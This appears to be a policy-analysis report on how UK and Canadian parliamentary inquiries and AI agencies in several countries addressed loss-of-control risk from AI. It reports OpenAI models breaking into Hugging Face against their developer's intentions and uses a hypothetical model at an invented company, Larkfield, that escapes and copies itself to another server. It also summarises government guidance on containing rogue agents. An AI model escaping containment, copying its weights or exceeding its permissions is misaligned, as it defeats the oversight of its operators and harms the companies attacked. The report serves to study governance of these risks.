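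## Parliamentary inquiries in the United Kingdom and Canada

The EU's code of practice could specify what companies must do about loss of control because it was backed by a binding law. As of spring 2026, neither the United Kingdom nor Canada had a general AI law, although three parliamentary committees had heard from about 160 witnesses in total, some mainly about privacy. In Britain, the committees gave loss of control a low priority before ministers had to decide anything. In Canada, a bill that might have covered part of the risk had not passed when the parliamentary session ended.

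### Advice that ministers can decline

California's committees amended SB 53 directly, but a British select committee can only make recommendations, and the government by convention replies within two months. A witness's warning becomes law only if a minister agrees with it, the government includes it in its legislative programme and both chambers approve it. The government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, so bills it does not back seldom get far. In May 2024 the House of Lords passed a bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, to create an AI regulator, but it lapsed within weeks when Parliament closed for an election.

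Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London studied seven Commons select committees and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government to measure how much of the committees' advice governments take. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees*, select committees probably addressed about 19,000 recommendations and conclusions to central government between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted around 40 percent of recommendations and carried out a similar share. When committees asked for a significant change of policy, they succeeded about a third of the time.

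The acceptance rate overstates committees' influence, because around 40 percent of the recommendations asked only for a small change or for the government to carry on as it was. A powerful ally also helps a committee get its recommendations accepted. The government accepts nearly 90 percent of those from the Public Accounts Committee, which shares the Treasury's interest in value for money.

The figures are old and don't cover the Lords, but they give a base rate, which most claims about under-translation lack. Compulsory safety tests for AI models would be a significant change, so a committee that asks for them should expect to fail about two times in three, whatever risk the tests address.

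### What witnesses said about loss of control

The House of Commons began an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The inquiry ended with the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). A separate inquiry into the models behind chatbots led to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

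| | Commons committee, May 2024 | Lords committee, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | 33 | 41 |
| Written evidence | More than 100 submissions | More than 900 pages |
| Place of loss of control | Under existential risk, the last of twelve "challenges" | Last of five threat models |
| View of existential risk | High impact, low probability | Almost certainly not within three years |
| Advice on legislation | Be ready to legislate if voluntary measures fail | Compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models |

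*The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, describes testimony from two Oxford researchers who were concerned about existential risk from AI. Michael Osborne believed that predictions of this risk could come true and saw nuclear arms control as a template for preventing it. Michael Cohen asked members to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if anybody pressed it. He said that if everyone understood this, there would be no race to reach it.

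Cohen's argument depends on that shared understanding. A government that doubts the danger, or suspects that a rival doubts it, still has a reason to race.

The committee's final report listed existential risk after eleven other challenges, starting with bias. The order may not have been a ranking, but the committee clearly advised regulators to concentrate on "here-and-now impacts". It said the national security services should take the lead on existential risk, with support from the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body.

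Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, told the Lords that he did not see a strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, who testified to the US Senate the same year, disagreed. He called language models "a piece of the puzzle" but not the direct path to superintelligence, because they couldn't yet make and carry out long-term plans. However, he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix that.

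The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee came closer to Blunsom's view. It thought existential risks were highly unlikely to materialise within ten years and called wider concern about them "exaggerated". This confidence seems hard to justify. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk, and the committee itself called this an "intelligence blind spot".

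The committee also discussed loss of control mostly as a cause of human extinction, even though its own list of threat models defines the term more modestly. In that definition, a highly capable machine pursues objectives that may not be obvious to humans or aligned with their wellbeing, which a system can do without threatening human survival.

The committee came closest to such a case when it discussed cyberattacks by agents that could improve and copy themselves, move around the internet semi-autonomously and use payment systems. It said these capabilities did not seem to exist yet but it could not rule out a sudden leap. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, within the three years the committee was considering. The attack fell far below the committee's threshold for a catastrophe, which was more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, but the AI systems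 did act against their developer's intentions.

In the House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, one peer noted that the committee had given existential risk seven of its report's 259 paragraphs. The peer compared precautions to fire insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but not for any particular one. The committee had proposed compulsory tests and had called it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies.

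### Replies from two governments

The Conservative government was more interested in catastrophic risks than the Lords committee was. Ministers had hosted the Bletchley summit, and the committee complained that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Ministerial reluctance therefore doesn't explain why the committees' reports gave so little space to loss of control.

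The government's interest did not lead to a bill. In December 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Commons committee that legislation took about a year on average and the next set of models would arrive within six months, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The government had preferred to act without waiting for a statute.

Donelan (2024), in her April reply to the Lords committee, agreed that a law aimed solely at language models would be too early, but wrote that "some binding measures will ultimately be required". The government's early findings suggested that existing law made it hard to hold developers accountable for some of the risks their models create. Donelan promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year, but her party lost power in July.

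The Commons committee published its report six days after the prime minister called the election, so the reply came from the new Labour government in January 2025. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reports that the government agreed AI-specific legislation was necessary. The government also promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and to put the safety institute on a statutory footing. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the consultation that spring.

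This went further than the committee had asked, since it had only wanted the government to be ready to legislate. But ministers soon sounded less definite:

- In July 2025, during questions on AI legislation, the science minister Lord Vallance pointed to the institute's work with companies, as the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records.
- In January 2026, a speaker in the Lords said it was still unclear how the government would eventually regulate AI, according to UK Parliament (2026).
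- In May 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the government was relying on the institute, on a growing industry of AI assurance firms and on "robust regulation at the point of use". A question about existential risk followed, according to UK Parliament.

Like the "precision regulation" IBM recommended to US senators, this approach would miss a model that escapes before anyone has put it to use.

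A researcher tallying accepted recommendations would count a success for the committee in January 2025, but by May 2026 the minister's list still didn't include a law on the most powerful AI models.

### What reached the British statute book

Ministers did legislate on other AI harms. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share an intimate image without consent, including an image that only appears to show the person. The Conservative government then tried to criminalise making sexual deepfakes through an amendment to its Criminal Justice Bill. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee welcomed the amendment and asked the next government to introduce something similar if the bill ran out of time. The bill ran out of time before becoming law.

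The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence covers a person who makes a fake nude and keeps it private, which the US TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. The committee had recommended this offence, but it was endorsing a policy that ministers had already drafted. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, had also campaigned for the offence and introduced her own bill.

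The same Act weakened some protections against automated decisions. Arnav Joshi, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, had warned the Lords committee that an earlier data bill would dilute people's rights, such as the right to contest decisions made by AI. That bill also lapsed at the election, but the 2025 Act made a similar change, letting organisations rely on automated decisions in more situations if they offer safeguards such as human review. So although witnesses could point to present harms from discrimination, their evidence secured no more protection against it than against loss of control.

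Parliament has also passed a law about machines that act without a human in control. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally not criminally responsible for how the car drives itself, and a company must answer for the car's behaviour. Legislators assigned this responsibility before such cars were common on British roads, but they could draw on years of work by the law reform commissions, and traffic law already recognised the harm. They had neither advantage with a general-purpose model that copies itself to another company's server.

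### Canada's Bill C-27

Unlike the British committees, the Canadian committee had a government bill that it could amend. Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, contained two privacy measures and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The AI act would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to identify and reduce the risks of harm or biased output from their use. It would also have let a minister order an organisation to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

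The act defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. That definition fits a patient injured by faulty software better than it fits loss of control. A death caused by an escaped system would count as harm, but disruption to an election or to government computers might not. The word "use" was another obstacle, for the same reason as in Britain.

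The original text left the definition of high-impact systems to later regulations. In autumn 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would have named seven classes in the act itself, including systems for hiring, health care and policing. The amendments would also have added duties for developers of general-purpose systems. None of the seven classes covered weapons or loss of control, but the duties on general-purpose systems might have covered some of those risks.

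Yoshua Bengio did not appear before the committee until early 2024, so his evidence there can't have prompted those proposals. The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology* lists him alongside two law professors and the head of the country's AI research strategy. Bengio wanted Canada to have a law, and in September 2024 he called the delay "unfortunate".

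Other witnesses disagreed about how fast to move and what to include. In January 2024, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the nonprofit AI Governance and Safety Canada, asked for a central AI agency, investment in AI safety and governance, international cooperation and a national conversation about AI. A member later reminded him of these requests in a Canadian House of Commons hearing. The bill could have created the agency, but the other three requests depended mostly on money, diplomacy and political effort.

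Jim Balsillie, former co-chief executive of the company behind BlackBerry, saw no advantage in being first with a law if it was wrong. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member, then listed the work already done: 86 witnesses, 20 meetings and 59 written briefs, plus more than 300 meetings and consultations by the government. The House of Commons of Canada transcript doesn't break these figures down, and many of the witnesses had come to talk about privacy.

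By September 2024 the committee still hadn't finished. *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is ‘unfortunate’* (Hemmadi, 2024) quotes Bengio's prediction that the AI act was "probably not going to go through". In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was suspended, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills.

The suspension of Parliament was the immediate cause of the bill's death, but the bill had already been before Parliament for two and a half years. Combining the AI act with privacy reform probably slowed it down, since the privacy measures came first in the text and members had to settle those too. A witness at another Canadian House of Commons hearing thought that separating the legislation would help. These events did not single out loss of control, since the protections against biased software and the new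 privacy rights died on the same day.

### Canadian hearings since 2025

Canadian committees have continued to take evidence on AI, although they have no general AI bill to amend. In November 2025, the Commons ethics committee heard from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about losing control of AI (House of Commons of Canada, 2025). A Senate committee has also questioned Bengio as part of a broad study of AI's effects.

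Tessari L'Allié returned to the industry committee in early 2026 and reported "some baby steps in the right direction", such as the creation of a Canadian AI safety institute. At another hearing, Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois asked Bengio whether a single committee devoted to AI should replace the separate studies. Bengio began with the need for better public education, according to the House of Commons of Canada transcript.

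Some legislative interest has moved to chatbots, as it did in the United States. In March 2026 a witness urged the Canadian House of Commons industry committee not to extend proposed online harms legislation to chatbots. The earlier online harms bill exempted private messages and didn't require companies to monitor users proactively, and the witness argued that covering chatbots would mean removing those privacy protections (House of Commons of Canada, 2026).

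### Influence without a statute

Defenders of parliamentary inquiries can argue that inquiries shouldn't be judged by whether they produce a law. Benton and Russell found seven other ways committees have influence, including bringing evidence together, changing ministers' priorities and making officials afraid of having to explain themselves in public.

Some evidence from Britain supports this. The Lords committee asked for an AI risk register aligned with the government's national security assessment, and Donelan replied that a team in her department was developing one. She also said the safety institute's first round of evaluations would cover loss of control. But the institute existed before the committee reported, so the committee can't take credit for those evaluations.

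Committees can also keep raising a subject with ministers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI, alongside Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies how people use AI at work. When Narayan appeared before the committee, its first subject after a general opening question was testing before release, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

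This kind of influence depends on ministers and companies choosing to cooperate. The Lords committee wanted the institute to publish warning indicators for catastrophic risk "as an immediate priority". Donelan replied by describing the institute's plans but did not commit to publishing any indicators. The Commons committee was worried by reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, and asked the government to name any developer that had refused access. A refusal would have gone against what companies had reportedly agreed at Bletchley, but the institute had no legal power to require access.

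## What government agencies are told to do about each risk

British ministers set up the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) without passing a law, so it can't make a company hand over a model. The equivalent US body can't either, for the same reason. Offices in the EU, California and New York have legal mandates that cover loss of control, but the two state offices mostly rely on companies to tell them what went wrong.

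### Why legislators delegate

A committee that hears Yoshua Bengio warn about escaped AI and William Dally call it science fiction can tell an agency to find out who is right. *Delegating Powers* (1999), by the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, argues that Congress leaves a decision to the executive when making the policy itself would mean more effort and political trouble for members than letting an agency make it. Congress is therefore more likely to delegate technical subjects. Delegating also lets members say they have acted, and blame the agency if things go badly.

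What an agency can do depends on the kind of mandate it has. After the escape at Larkfield, the invented AI company, an agency told to study such escapes can publish a report without the company's help. An agency that receives reports gets Larkfield's own account, but only if the escape meets the legal definition and the company admits to it. An agency that tests models can try to provoke an escape itself, but Larkfield can turn its staff away unless the law requires the company to cooperate. Only an agency with the power to forbid can keep the model off the market. Studying, receiving reports and testing are all at step 3 on the five-step scale.

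Reporting systems are attractive because they require few resources. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that Congress prefers relying on complaints from aggrieved people, which they called "fire alarms", to looking for problems itself. That works for consumer fraud because victims complain, but if an AI model escapes without harming anyone, there is no victim to complain.

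Congress has passed many AI laws that don't regulate developers. None of the 147 enacted laws that CSET analysed, the last of them from March 2025, set general rules for the most advanced models. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which imposes a removal duty on platforms, came two months later. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes ten bills that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026. They would have agencies fund training, write voluntary guidelines, run pilots and improve measurements, but none would put a duty on an AI developer. The committee oversees research agencies, though, so its bills probably focus more on study than those of Congress as a whole.

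### Five agencies compared

| Body | Legal basis | Risks named | Loss of control | Main powers | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Executive decision | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Not named | Tests by voluntary agreement | $10 million a year |
| UK AI Security Institute | Executive decision | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Not in the list, though the minister raised it separately | Tests by voluntary agreement | About $80 million a year |
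| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act | Systemic risks; the code of practice lists four | Named in the code | Can demand information, inspect models and restrict sales; the Commission can fine | 36 people in its evaluation unit in August 2026 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Statute (SB 53) | Catastrophic risks | Named | Receives incident reports; the attorney general enforces | An existing emergency agency |
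| New York office in the Department of Financial Services | Statute (RAISE Act) | Catastrophic risks | Named | Receives incident reports, writes rules, charges fees | A new office; the law starts in January 2027 |

The US centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. FedScoop reports that Congress has never formally authorised the centre, so a commerce secretary can change its remit just by announcing it.

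The centre is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and a successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will politicise the centre's findings, while others think it could bring more money and attention.

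The centre has also had little say in decisions, despite its expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and when the administration delayed and then approved an OpenAI model.

New York's office has more authority than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It lets the office make rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Alston & Bird adds that the department will charge fees and publish an annual report on AI safety. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

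The office could explain in its rules what "loss of control" means, but it probably couldn't make Larkfield report a harmless escape, because the statute, as IRMI quotes it, requires death or bodily injury. A broader federal definition might cover such an escape, and Davis Polk notes that the office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

### How two institutes lost the word "safety"

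The UK government launched its institute in November 2023 to explore all the risks of AI, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Ministers later said its first round of evaluations would cover loss of control.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, that the UK's AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

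Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change". Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said publicly that the focus had been on security from the start. If so, the institute gave up little by dropping bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Either way, the government institute dropped discrimination, a harm with documented victims, from its remit. Kyle's department said it would address discrimination through other programmes.

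The press release didn't mention loss of control. But ten days later, on February 24, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons technology committee, that ministers had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He credited the warning to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. As with California's SB 53, an expert report is a better-documented source for the wording than any hearing. Kyle's written statement to Parliament, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, has the same date as the letter, so MPs had no chance to examine the decision before he announced it.

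US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute on June 3, 2025, at President Trump's direction. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The institute's new tasks included looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, tracking international competition, and opposing foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

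AI policy commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the same core mission under another name. MacKenzie has a point about weapons and cyberattacks, which the centre still had orders to test for, but Carvao's reading fits loss of control better. In June 2025 nobody could point to a model that had escaped and done damage, so an official told to focus on demonstrable risks had an easy reason to set loss of control aside. The following March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas, which covered spreading American AI, competing with China and keeping AI secure.

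Neither government cited a hearing as a reason for the new name or remit. Britain made its change days after an AI summit in Paris, and the United States made its change after a new president took office.

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the US centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 sentence about demonstrable risks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The risks it lists still don't include loss of control, although OpenAI's models had by then broken into Hugging Face.

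### Commerce or Energy

A statute would make the US centre harder to redirect. According to MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte announced plans for one at a House hearing in early 2026, building on the recommendations of a bipartisan task force he had co-led. He made the announcement as chair, so a witness probably didn't prompt it.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the centre to measure risks from AI and reduce misuse. It lists cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but doesn't mention loss of control, though the director could take any other action needed to measure AI's risks. Testing would be voluntary for companies, and the centre could not make or enforce rules.

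One clause could even hinder other regulators, because it would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer gave the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. If Larkfield told the centre about its escaped model, it might later argue that California couldn't act on that information. California could presumably still act on evidence it obtained independently.

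The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026. The main dispute was over the $20 million a year that the bill authorises. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, the figure in a broader draft law he had written with Representative Lori Trahan, but then withdrew the amendment. FedScoop (2026) reported that at a later House hearing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". A trade group quoted by Senator Young's office in support of a Senate bill said the UK institute had ten times the centre's staff and funding.

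Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which names loss of control and would assign the testing to the Department of Energy, hasn't had a vote. The mandate that has moved forward leaves out loss of control, but it is also voluntary and inexpensive, which may explain its progress just as well as the omission does.

### Working on loss of control without a statute

In October 2026 the US centre addressed loss of control, although no law required it to. It published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Townsend (2026) reported on them for the security trade press in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

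NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an agent obeying commands that a hacker hid in a web page doesn't count as a control incident. This distinction is close to the one between misuse and loss of control, which legislators have struggled to define.

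The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It would cover Larkfield's model even if the model had only used permissions that an engineer left open, because the agencies' examples include exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error". The agencies also define near-misses, which SB 53 doesn't.

The agencies advise developers to restrict any channel through which an agent could copy model weights, limit its network access to approved destinations, and assume that it will often find and exploit security flaws. Developers should be able to shut an agent down quickly, and should check that containment works before letting it resume. The agencies also advise companies to notify the government. All ten practices are voluntary, so Larkfield could ignore them without breaking a federal rule.

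The work began with the president's AI Action Plan, which told NIST and the centre to work with industry on responding to AI failures (quoted in Raunak and Cihon's slides, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST then held a workshop on May 14, 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. More than 400 people took part, and the subjects included harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

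This is decent evidence that an agency can take up a risk its founding documents leave out. It is weaker evidence that agencies will keep working on such a risk in years without incidents, because the centre published its detailed guidance only after AI agents had attacked real companies. By then, loss of control had become a demonstrable risk in the ordinary sense of the term.

### When a mandate lapses

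President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful AI models, including ones that could evade human control, to give the Commerce Department their safety-test results. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished a rule for regular reports. Congress had not put the reporting duty into a statute of its own, so a president could end it without Congress.

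An agency can also stay open while doing less of a task it was given. ABC News reported that in August 2026 members of Congress asked why the US centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely some AI systems performed. ABC News went too far in saying that the centre has stopped publishing its research, since NIST lists an entry on a Chinese model released that August, as well as the October practices and a draft open for comment until February 2027. But the models named in its recent entries are all Chinese, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI.

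The AI Security and Innovation Act wouldn't fully solve either problem. The centre's director could choose whether to publish an evaluation and would need a developer's consent to disclose information the developer had supplied. The centre's legal mandate would expire after five years.
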